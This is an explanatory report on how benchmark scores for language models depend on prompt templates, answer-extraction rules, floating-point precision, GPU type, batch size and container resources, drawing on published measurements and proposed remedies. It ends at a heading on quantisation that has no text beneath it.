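# Quantisation, hardware and prompt structure as controlled variables in comparing language models on benchmarks

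## What does a benchmark score depend on besides the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take a text and calculate how probable each possible continuation is. The score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. Besides the model, the score depends on the wording around each question, the number format used in the calculation, the machine, the software, and the rule for reading the answer, though people tend to quote it as a property of the model alone.

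In an extreme case, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test set, with the same prompts and marking rule each time, and changed only the maximum length of the answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The first score is obviously misleading, because the limit cut off every answer. Most effects of this kind are smaller and harder to notice.

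### From the benchmark file to the prompt

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 fields. One of its chemistry items asks for the most common naturally occurring form of silicon, with the options (A) metallic element, (B) sulfide, (C) fluoride and (D) oxide, which is correct. In the version in EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, an item like this is a short record that includes the list of choices, the letter of the correct one and a subject label.

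The evaluator then adds a prompt template, the fixed text and layout around each item. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the example prompt for the silicon item has a line above the question introducing multiple-choice questions about chemistry, and it ends with the word "Answer:". EvalScope's MMLU template includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line in a set format. Some evaluators also put a few solved examples before the item, which makes the prompt "few-shot" rather than "zero-shot".

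Even simple benchmarks have no standard prompt. The research organisation Epoch AI found that four public evaluation libraries use four different prompt templates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Only some of the libraries add a system message, a general instruction that precedes the question. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings on one of OpenAI's open models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but 198 questions are too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

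Models trained for conversation are also designed to receive prompts in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the model's turn begins. The template comes with the model, but the evaluator or a default in the evaluation library determines whether to apply it. A commercial service applies its own version, which the evaluator can't see. Evaluators can also choose how to arrange examples within the template. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an MMLU set-up in which each of five solved examples becomes a separate exchange in a conversation, whereas other evaluators would put all five in one block of text.

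Finally, the tokenizer, which is also part of the model, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the letter D is token 35, while D with a space before it is token 423. The model assigns each its own probability, so an evaluator measuring the probability of the answer "D" must choose one. That choice is tied to whether the prompt ends with a space after "Answer:". *Mind the Gap* found published papers that made each choice.

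### From the prompt to the next token

A model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training has fixed. The inference engine, the software that loads the model and generates text from it (vLLM and llama.cpp are common ones), turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by weights and combine them. The intermediate results are the activations. Unlike the weights, they are different for every prompt. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, and at the end of it the engine multiplies the last list of activations, h, by a final matrix of weights, W:

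z = W h

The result contains one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of logits between 32,000 and 152,000. A higher logit means a more probable token. If the model gets the silicon item right, the logit for D is higher than those for A, B and C.

The computer has to store these numbers in some format. The usual formats write a number as a sign, a power of two (the exponent) and a fraction (the mantissa), so its value is ±1.mantissa × 2^exponent. The leading 1 is always there, so it doesn't need to be stored.

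| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |

The rounding example comes from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). A floating-point format's exponent bits set its range, and its mantissa bits set its precision. FP16's largest value is 65,504. BF16 has about the same range as FP32, but its steps are eight times coarser than FP16's. In either 16-bit format, rounding can shift a logit slightly and so occasionally change which token has the highest logit.

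Quantisation means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits than the developer used to train it. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and about 4 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, but the 4-bit format rounds every weight to one of a small set of values.

Evaluators who run a model themselves can choose its numerical precision, but they often leave it at the default. Du and colleagues point out that one server may run a model in BF16 and another in FP16 because of an unnoticed library setting. Storage and calculation can also use different formats. For example, Yuan and colleagues' addition to vLLM keeps the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in FP32. Evaluators have less control over the type and number of graphics processors and the number of prompts that the engine handles together. These depend on the available hardware,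 and commercial services seldom disclose them.

The engine must now pick a token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the one with the highest logit. Under sampling it draws a token at random, and the probability of token v is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why evaluators write "temperature 0" when they mean greedy. The engine appends the token to the text and runs another forward pass, and so on until it produces an end marker or hits the length limit.

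The evaluator chooses the decoding rule, the temperature and the length limit, but often by accepting the defaults. In the four libraries that Epoch AI compared, the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the last. Some services do not support every sampling setting, and some cut answers off below the length they advertise.

### From tokens to a mark

There are two common ways of getting from the model's output to a letter. One of them generates no text at all. The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable as its answer. For a single letter this takes one forward pass. Where the options are longer, the usual measure is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

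L(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … 

Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, divide this sum by the number of tokens because short answers would otherwise have an advantage.

The other way is to let the model write an answer and then extract the letter, typically with a text pattern that matches something like "Answer: D". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, which have not yet learned to answer in a set format, while matching written answers is standard for models that have been trained further.

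The rule used to extract answers from a model's output can affect the score more than any earlier step. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and marked the identical text with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. *AuditKIT* (2026) reports a similar case with three models labelling 100 sentences as positive or negative. With near-exact matching, they scored 93%, 90% and 58%. When a text pattern extracted the labels instead, the lowest-scoring model caught up, because it had given correct answers in different wording, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

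The *LFM2 Technical Report* says that its scores come from an internal evaluation program because the parsers in open-source programs may miss correct answers. If the most probable token is not a valid letter, the internal program uses the most probable of A, B, C and D. This is a sensible precaution, but an outsider who runs LFM2 through a stricter public library is not repeating the developer's measurement.

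The last step, marking, compares each letter with the answer key and averages the results over all items. Choices made in earlier steps may conflict with each other by this point. Verma scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three of these gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth applied a chat template and looked for the answer letter at the first position of the reply, where this model did not reliably put it. It gave a score of 21.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

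### Configurations and confounds

A configuration is the full set of conditions under which a model is run on a benchmark. Suppose an evaluator runs model A in 4 bits on a workstation and model B in 16 bits through a commercial service, and B scores 3 percentage points higher. B may be the better model, or quantisation may have lowered A's score by 3 points, or the service may wrap its prompts differently. Numerical precision, machine and engine are all confounds here, meaning conditions that differ along with the model, so that their effects cannot be separated from the model's. Asking more questions would measure the gap more precisely but would not show what caused it.

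Benchmark comparisons often vary more than the model, usually for practical reasons. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested eight open models, some in BF16 through vLLM, one in the 8-bit format FP8, and one in the 4-bit format MXFP4 through a different engine, Ollama, because no other engine ran that model stably on the available hardware. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran 30 local deployments on a single Dell desktop, each in Ollama's default quantisation. The hardware was therefore the same throughout, but the precision may not have been, since the default can differ from model to model. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by log-likelihood and closed models by their written answers, because they could not obtain the closed models' probabilities, and reported both in one table. Only the closed models could get an item wrong by breaking the answer format. The best open model scored 89.4% and the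 best closed one 90.9%, a gap small enough for the difference in scoring to matter.

Evaluators can remove confounds by turning them into controlled variables. In this report, a controlled variable is a condition that the evaluator sets deliberately, either at one value for every model or at several values in turn. Many textbooks reserve the term for conditions that stay constant, but *A Systematic Approach to Planning for a Designed Industrial Experiment* (Coleman and Montgomery, 1993) lists "control variables" separately from factors to be "held constant". A condition that a study varies on purpose is a factor, and each value it takes is a level. If the evaluator in the example ran each model in both 4 and 16 bits, precision would be a factor with two levels.

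An evaluator can do one of three things with a condition.

- **Hold it fixed.** Every model runs in 16 bits, say. This is cheap and removes the confound, but JMP's *Factors in Designed Experiments*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, warns that the result is then known to hold only for the value chosen.
- **Vary it systematically.** Every model runs at every level. This takes more runs and shows whether the comparison comes out the same way each time. NIST's *Process Improvement*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, recommends it for anyone who wants to claim that one alternative is better over a wide range of conditions.
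- **Let it vary and average over it.** This suits conditions that the evaluator cannot set or does not care about, such as the random numbers used in sampling. It works only if the condition varies independently of the model. If a service happens to run all of A's prompts on one type of processor and all of B's on another, averaging leaves the confound exactly where it was. NIST therefore insists on randomising the order of runs.

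In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open models, all quantised to the same 4-bit format, on the same items. They varied the prompt template, the decoding setting, the number of solved examples and the scoring rule. When a setting used sampling, they averaged the results over five random seeds. They limit their claims to 4-bit models on consumer hardware. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that its ranking may not carry over to other hardware, precisions or prompt templates.

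### Errors in a score and errors in a difference

How much a condition matters depends on what the score is for. Someone checking whether a model reaches 80%, or whether a developer's published number is right, needs the absolute score to be correct, while someone choosing between two models needs only the difference between their scores to be correct.

Write S(A, c) for the score of model A in configuration c. When A runs in configuration c₁ and B in c₂, the difference between their scores splits into two parts:

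S(A, c₁) − S(B, c₂) = [S(A, c₂) − S(B, c₂)] + [S(A, c₁) − S(A, c₂)]

The first bracket compares the models under the same conditions. The second is the effect on A of changing the conditions, and does not depend on B. In the example, B led by 3 points. If running A in 16 bits through the service would have raised its score by 4 points, A would be 1 point ahead under those conditions.

Giving both models the same configuration makes the second bracket zero. The absolute scores may still be wrong, but a shared error doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is the same size for both models. For example, an extraction rule that lowers both scores by 5 points doesn't change the difference between them.

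The same change in setup often affects models by different amounts. *Mind the Gap* compared two ways of tokenising the space before the answer, applying each to both models. With the space in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 82.31% on MMLU and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 81.93%. With the space in the answer token, Llama gained 0.29 points and Qwen gained 1.31, which put Qwen ahead. Verma found much larger differences when repeating the MMLU comparison across model families. Scores based on written answers and scores based on letter probabilities after a chat template differed by 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Ranking all three by letter probabilities would put the Qwen model at chance level, even though the scoring method was the same for each.

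## Why does the same model give different answers on different hardware?

Even under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, a model can answer the same prompt differently when the evaluator moves it to another type of graphics processor (GPU), spreads it over more GPUs, or lets the inference engine handle a different number of prompts together. All three changes affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because it rounds the result of every addition, a different order can produce a different total.

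Hardware can also change a score without changing any number in the model's calculations. If a machine is slow or short of memory, some tasks time out or crash.

### Why the order of addition matters

Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so a total between the two rounds down to 1 if it is below about 1.0039 and up to 1.0078 otherwise.

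- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). FP32 gives the same total in both orders here because its steps are much finer, but adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders changes the last bits of an FP32 total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

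Most of a language model's computation consists of much longer sums. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested matrix multiplications from models with 8 billion weights. Each number in the results was the sum of 4,096 or 14,336 products.

### How hardware changes the order

A GPU does thousands of additions at once. A kernel is the program that organises one step of this work, such as a matrix multiplication. For a matrix multiplication, the kernel typically divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of the GPU's processing units. If there are too few tiles to keep all the units busy, the kernel may also split each sum across several units and combine the subtotals. This technique, called split-K, is often several times faster when the engine is handling few prompts. But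 it computes (a + b) + (c + d) instead of ((a + b) + c) + d, which can change the rounded result.

The most efficient number of segments depends on the GPU. Cooper and colleagues compared three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, which have 108, 142 and 114 processing units. For the same multiplication, a common rule for keeping all the units busy split the sums into 2 segments on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. Some software instead times many kernel configurations on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on the three GPUs, it picked the same configuration on all of them for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single A100 changed the winner for one shape, because two configurations were almost equally fast.

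The arithmetic can also differ. Modern Nvidia GPUs do most matrix multiplication on specialised circuits called tensor cores. Nvidia does not document how these round internally, and it has changed the rounding between generations. With tensor cores switched on, the A100 and L40S gave identical results in all nine of Cooper and colleagues' test cases, while the H100's results differed from theirs in every case. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a matrix calculation that came to 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

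The number of GPUs matters because an engine that runs a model on several GPUs usually splits each matrix among them. Each GPU computes part of a sum and the engine adds the parts together, so going from two GPUs to four changes how it divides the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post from the developers of the SGLang engine, reports that runs on one or two GPUs add the parts in a consistent order, but runs on more GPUs need modified kernels to do so.

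Batch size, the number of prompts that the engine processes together, is easier to overlook. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass normally contains no kernels that add subtotals in order of arrival. The unpredictable order in which a GPU's units finish therefore doesn't normally explain varying answers, although this is a common explanation and Yuan and colleagues also give it. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits each time. Kernels that add in order of arrival do exist, and one that Cooper and colleagues tested returned 50 different results in 50 runs for most shapes.

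The batch size does vary. A kernel that needs split-K to keep the GPU busy with one prompt may not need it with 200, so a prompt's activations depend on how many other prompts are in the batch. On a commercial service, that depends on how many other people are using it. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

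Most kernels do their internal additions in FP32, even when the model runs in BF16. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the machine instructions and found that the main source of error is the rounding between kernels, when each one converts its FP32 result to 16 bits before passing it on. If two GPUs produce very slightly different FP32 totals, rounding usually removes the difference. But if the totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the rounded values differ by a whole BF16 step. Later layers then amplify the error, which grew roughly exponentially with depth in the models they studied.

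### When a rounding error changes a token

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the leading token is far ahead of the others. Cooper and colleagues turned this observation into a formula. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits at some position in the answer, and let Δ be the amount by which g differs between two GPUs. The choice of token can change only if the shift is larger than the gap. The chance of a change at one position is therefore

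p = ½ · E[ P(g < |Δ|) ]

where P(g < |Δ|) is the share of positions with a gap smaller than a given shift, and E averages over the shifts that occur. The factor of ½ is there because a shift is equally likely to widen the gap, which changes nothing. An answer of L tokens stays the same only if no token changes, so the chance that it differs somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

Only the first change matters, because from then on the model is continuing a different text.

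A gap of 1 nat between the top two logits makes the leading token about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million positions and found a median gap of 4 to 19 nats, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats. For values of x up to 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a gap smaller than x is roughly proportional to x, with a constant of proportionality of 0.06 to 0.17 per nat.

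The table applies the formula to a 500-token answer, with a density of 0.1 per nat. The shifts are the medians that Cooper and colleagues measured for ordinary BF16 and for a method that does all the arithmetic in FP32. The FP32 comparison is between an A100 and an L40S.

| | BF16 | FP32 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Median shift between GPUs (nats) | 0.063 | 0.000018 |
| Share of positions with a smaller gap | 0.63% | 0.00018% |
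| Chance of a change per token, p | 0.315% | 0.00009% |
| Chance that a 500-token answer differs | 79% | 0.05% |

These figures are rough because they use a median in place of the whole distribution of shifts. Where the share of small gaps is proportional to x, the result depends on the average shift, which a few large shifts would raise well above the median. The formula also treats gaps and shifts as independent. Cooper and colleagues used the full distributions. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, with rates from 0.08% to 100%, their prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate in the median case. That is close enough to trust the mechanism, but not to predict a particular model's result.

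Under this formula, longer answers are more likely to diverge. An evaluator who compares the probabilities of the letters A to D needs only one token per item, so at 0.3% per token about three items in 1,000 would change, though the gaps at an answer letter may differ from those in running text. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning is almost certain to diverge in BF16.

Zhu and colleagues found that changed answers to medical exam questions were rare until the accumulated error reached a threshold, and then became much more common. They conclude that keeping errors below this threshold is enough. Cooper and colleagues found no such threshold in their data, where making the error ten times smaller made changed answers ten times rarer but never eliminated them. The disagreement hardly matters for benchmark scores, since one changed answer in several thousand is negligible. It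 matters more to someone who has to reproduce a particular answer exactly, for example for an audit.

### How often answers differ

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks on an A100, an L40S and an H100, with the same software and greedy decoding. They also fixed the date in one model's chat template, because differences between runs on different days had looked like an effect of hardware. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and AIME'24 has the 30 problems from a 2024 competition for US school students. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the text generated in BF16 differed between at least two of the GPUs.

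| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.6 | 79.6 | 86.7 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 83.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.9 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate of 79% falls inside this range, but it is for one pair of GPUs. The measured figures cover three pairs and three repeated runs, which gives each problem more chances to differ. On average, the texts diverged after 65 to 208 tokens. With FP32 arithmetic, the share of problems with different texts fell to between 0 and 0.51%. Answers also varied on a single GPU. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, between 6% and 25% of repeated BF16 runs of a problem differed because the engine had grouped the prompts into different batches.

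### Changed answers and changed scores

A model's output text can change without changing its score. Yuan and colleagues measured both. They ran four models in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), and repeated each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The benchmarks were AIME'24, MATH500 and three difficulty levels of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

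The table gives the results for the two mathematics benchmarks under greedy decoding. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of problems for which the text differed between configurations. The last three show the standard deviation of the score over the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Text differs: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Score SD: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
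|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME'24 (30 problems)** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100 | 100 | 6.7 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| **MATH500 (500 problems)** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6 | 86.0 | 5.8 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
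| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100 | 87.8 | 6.0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6 | 36.0 | 9.2 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

On MATH500, nearly all the BF16 outputs changed, but the scores typically moved by only about one point. Many token changes are harmless, such as "that" in place of "the", and a model can reach the right answer by more than one route. When correctness changes, some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the effects on the score partly cancel out. The BF16 scores on LiveCodeBench were similarly stable, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.3 points.

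Scores vary far more on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model's success on every problem were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, almost exactly the highest figure in the table. Yuan and colleagues summarise their result as a variation in accuracy of up to 9%, but this is a standard deviation, and the gap between the best and worst scores was larger. On the A100 alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 36.7% and 53.3% in BF16, or 11 to 16 problems out of 30.

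A spread of this size can hide a real difference between models. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues drew 64 random samples per problem, and the two reasoning models averaged 54.4% and 43.9% in FP32. That 10.5-point gap is smaller than the 16.7 points by which one model's greedy score moved when only the batch size and number of GPUs changed. A single greedy run of each model could easily rank them in the wrong order.

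Answer length varied even more than the scores. For the two reasoning models on AIME'24, the standard deviation of answer length in BF16, averaged over problems, was about 9,200 and 9,300 tokens, with a maximum length of 32,768. For the other two models it was 211 and 119 tokens, with a maximum of 2,048. In FP32 it was zero for all four. Researchers who claim to have shortened a model's reasoning therefore also need to rule out a hardware effect.

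Token probabilities were slightly less stable on the A100 than on the L40S in nearly every comparison, and usually slightly less stable with smaller batches. Using four GPUs instead of two generally made them slightly less stable on the L40S, but often not on the A100. Yuan and colleagues saw no clear pattern of this kind in the benchmark scores. On AIME'24 in BF16, for example, the Qwen-based reasoning model's scores varied more on the L40S, while the Llama-based model's scores varied more on the A100.

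Each model has near-ties between candidate tokens in different places, so moving to a new GPU may raise one model's score and lower another's. Using the same GPU for both models therefore does not cancel the error, and an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each type of GPU. The error behaves like random noise, so evaluators can reduce it by averaging over more items or more runs.

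### What happens when the answers are sampled

Averaging over random samples reduces the variation between configurations. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.7 on two and four A100s with the same three batch sizes. In BF16, the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across the six configurations of 1.72 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.37 with 64. The mean over the six configurations hardly depended on precision, at 54.9% in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32. For the Llama-based reasoning model on MATH500, with only four samples per problem, the means were 84.8% in BF16 and 83.8% in FP32.

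FP32 usually gave the most stable averages, but there were exceptions. With 64 samples per problem, the standard deviation of the Qwen-based reasoning model's AIME'24 score was 0.74 points in FP32 and 0.37 in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small benchmark and random sampling, which is plausible because a standard deviation calculated from six scores is very uncertain.

Changing the batch size can probably also alter scores by changing which random numbers each answer receives, and FP32 cannot prevent this. With 16 samples per AIME'24 problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's FP32 scores at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 were 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% on two GPUs, and exactly the same on four. The number of GPUs made no difference, so rounding is unlikely to explain the differences between batch sizes.

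FP32 makes a result repeatable but not necessarily representative. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in every FP32 configuration. It might have scored differently if near-ties between tokens had been resolved differently, and the BF16 runs produced several other scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars for those with enough compute, and FP32 for those who rely on a single greedy run.

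### Remedies and what they cost

Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions, or make it rare by greatly reducing the rounding errors.

Batch-invariant kernels add up each prompt's numbers in the same order however many other prompts are in the batch, which means giving up the fastest method for some batch sizes. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 of its texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to 34%. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 distinct outputs before the change and only one after it. vLLM now includes batch-invariant kernels too, but an A100 and an H100 running them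 can still produce different outputs.

LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues added to vLLM, reduces the errors by converting each 16-bit weight matrix to FP32 just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than running everything in FP32, but FP32 arithmetic is still slow. Yuan and colleagues estimate that full FP32 takes twice as long as BF16, while Zhu and colleagues measured their FP32 pipeline as 4.2 to 13.1 times slower per token, depending on the GPU and model. LayerCast also leaves the order of addition to Nvidia's library, so two types of GPU still compute slightly different logits, but the differences are so small that both produce the same token nearly every time.

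Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse combines the two approaches. It calculates in FP32 and sets the order of addition from the matrix's shape alone, so that every GPU performs the same operations. Instead of tensor cores, it uses a simpler instruction whose result an international standard specifies to the last bit. It converts the weights to FP32 inside the processor, whereas LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy to memory and reads it back. As a result, ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

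ReproFuse's matrix multiplications gave bit-for-bit identical results on the A100, L40S and H100, and the final texts were identical in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other combination, the H100 produced a different text for one GSM8K problem, but the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, the part of the model that combines information from different tokens, which ReproFuse does not replace. All these tests used one GPU at a time.

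Some compromises need fewer resources than running the whole model in FP32. Zhu and colleagues' method, HEAL, approximates FP32 by carrying the rounding error as a separate 16-bit number, and increases the time per token by 70% to 120%. Du and colleagues recalculate only the final step, from the last activations to the logits, in FP32, and only when the leading tokens are close. This made outputs in different precisions agree more often, but the benefit depended on both the GPU and the model. For TinyLlama, the share of identical outputs rose by 22 percentage points on an A10G and by 12 on an A100. For Qwen2.5-3B, the A10G showed the smallest gain of any card, 3 points.

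| Remedy | Same answer at any batch size? | Same answer on A100, L40S and H100? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | 34% more time on average in SGLang |
| LayerCast | Nearly always | For at least 99.4% of problems | Roughly the speed of FP32, with 34% less memory |
| ReproFuse | Yes, up to 64 prompts at once | For all but one problem | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

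Exact repeatability is useful for finding bugs or checking a published number. But someone who wants to know which model is better usually gains more by using the computing time these remedies take to run additional items or samples, because making a score on 30 problems repeatable doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only 30 problems.

### Chips from different makers

The same mechanisms apply to hardware from other makers. Zhu and colleagues found that AMD's GPUs also do most of their internal arithmetic in FP32, which leaves rounding between kernels as the main source of error. Thinking Machines Lab notes that answers depend on batch size on Google's TPUs and on CPUs as well. SGLang's deterministic mode can run on AMD hardware, but it makes results repeatable only on the same kind of chip and doesn't make them match results from an Nvidia chip. Cooper and colleagues call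 bit-for-bit agreement across makers an open problem, because the software differs as well as the chips.

That software can do more damage than rounding. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate bugs intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's model. Commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. Unlike rounding, a bug of this kind pushes scores in one direction, so averaging over more runs during the same weeks would not have removed the error. (Inference engines also differ from one another on the same chip, as *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found with five of them.)

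### Time limits and memory

Speed and memory matter most in agentic benchmarks, where the model works through a task in many steps, writing and running programs. The programs run in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power, usually separate from the GPU that runs the model. A task can fail if the container has too little memory or processing power.

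Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

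Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The Claude model, the tasks and the program connecting them stayed the same. Container errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference.

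Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors by almost two thirds but did not measurably change the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The additional memory let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

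Models differ in how much they benefit from extra memory. When asked to fit a statistical model, some start by installing a standard set of data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Even when every model has the same limit, a tight one therefore favours models that write the mathematics from scratch, while a generous one favours those that install the packages.

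The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where models fix problems in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction in several of Anthropic's own models, though its size varied, and the company had not rigorously tested other developers' models. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the resource settings are known and matched. This rule of thumb is sensible but rests mainly on one benchmark.

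Anthropic recommends specifying two amounts of resources for each task, one that the container is guaranteed and a higher one at which it is shut down. It advises choosing them so that scores at the two amounts do not differ measurably. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks, and some of the largest gains in pass rates came from tasks that had failed because of mismatched resources. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processing power and memory, which led to fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

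When a benchmark has a time limit, the speed of the GPU can also affect the score, because a model that produces tokens more slowly gets through fewer steps before the limit. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because the service responded more slowly when it was busy, though they did not measure this. An evaluator who switches an agentic benchmark to FP32 to reduce rounding errors and make the answers repeatable, but keeps the same time limit, may lower the score by making the model several times slower.

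## What does quantisation do to a model's score?

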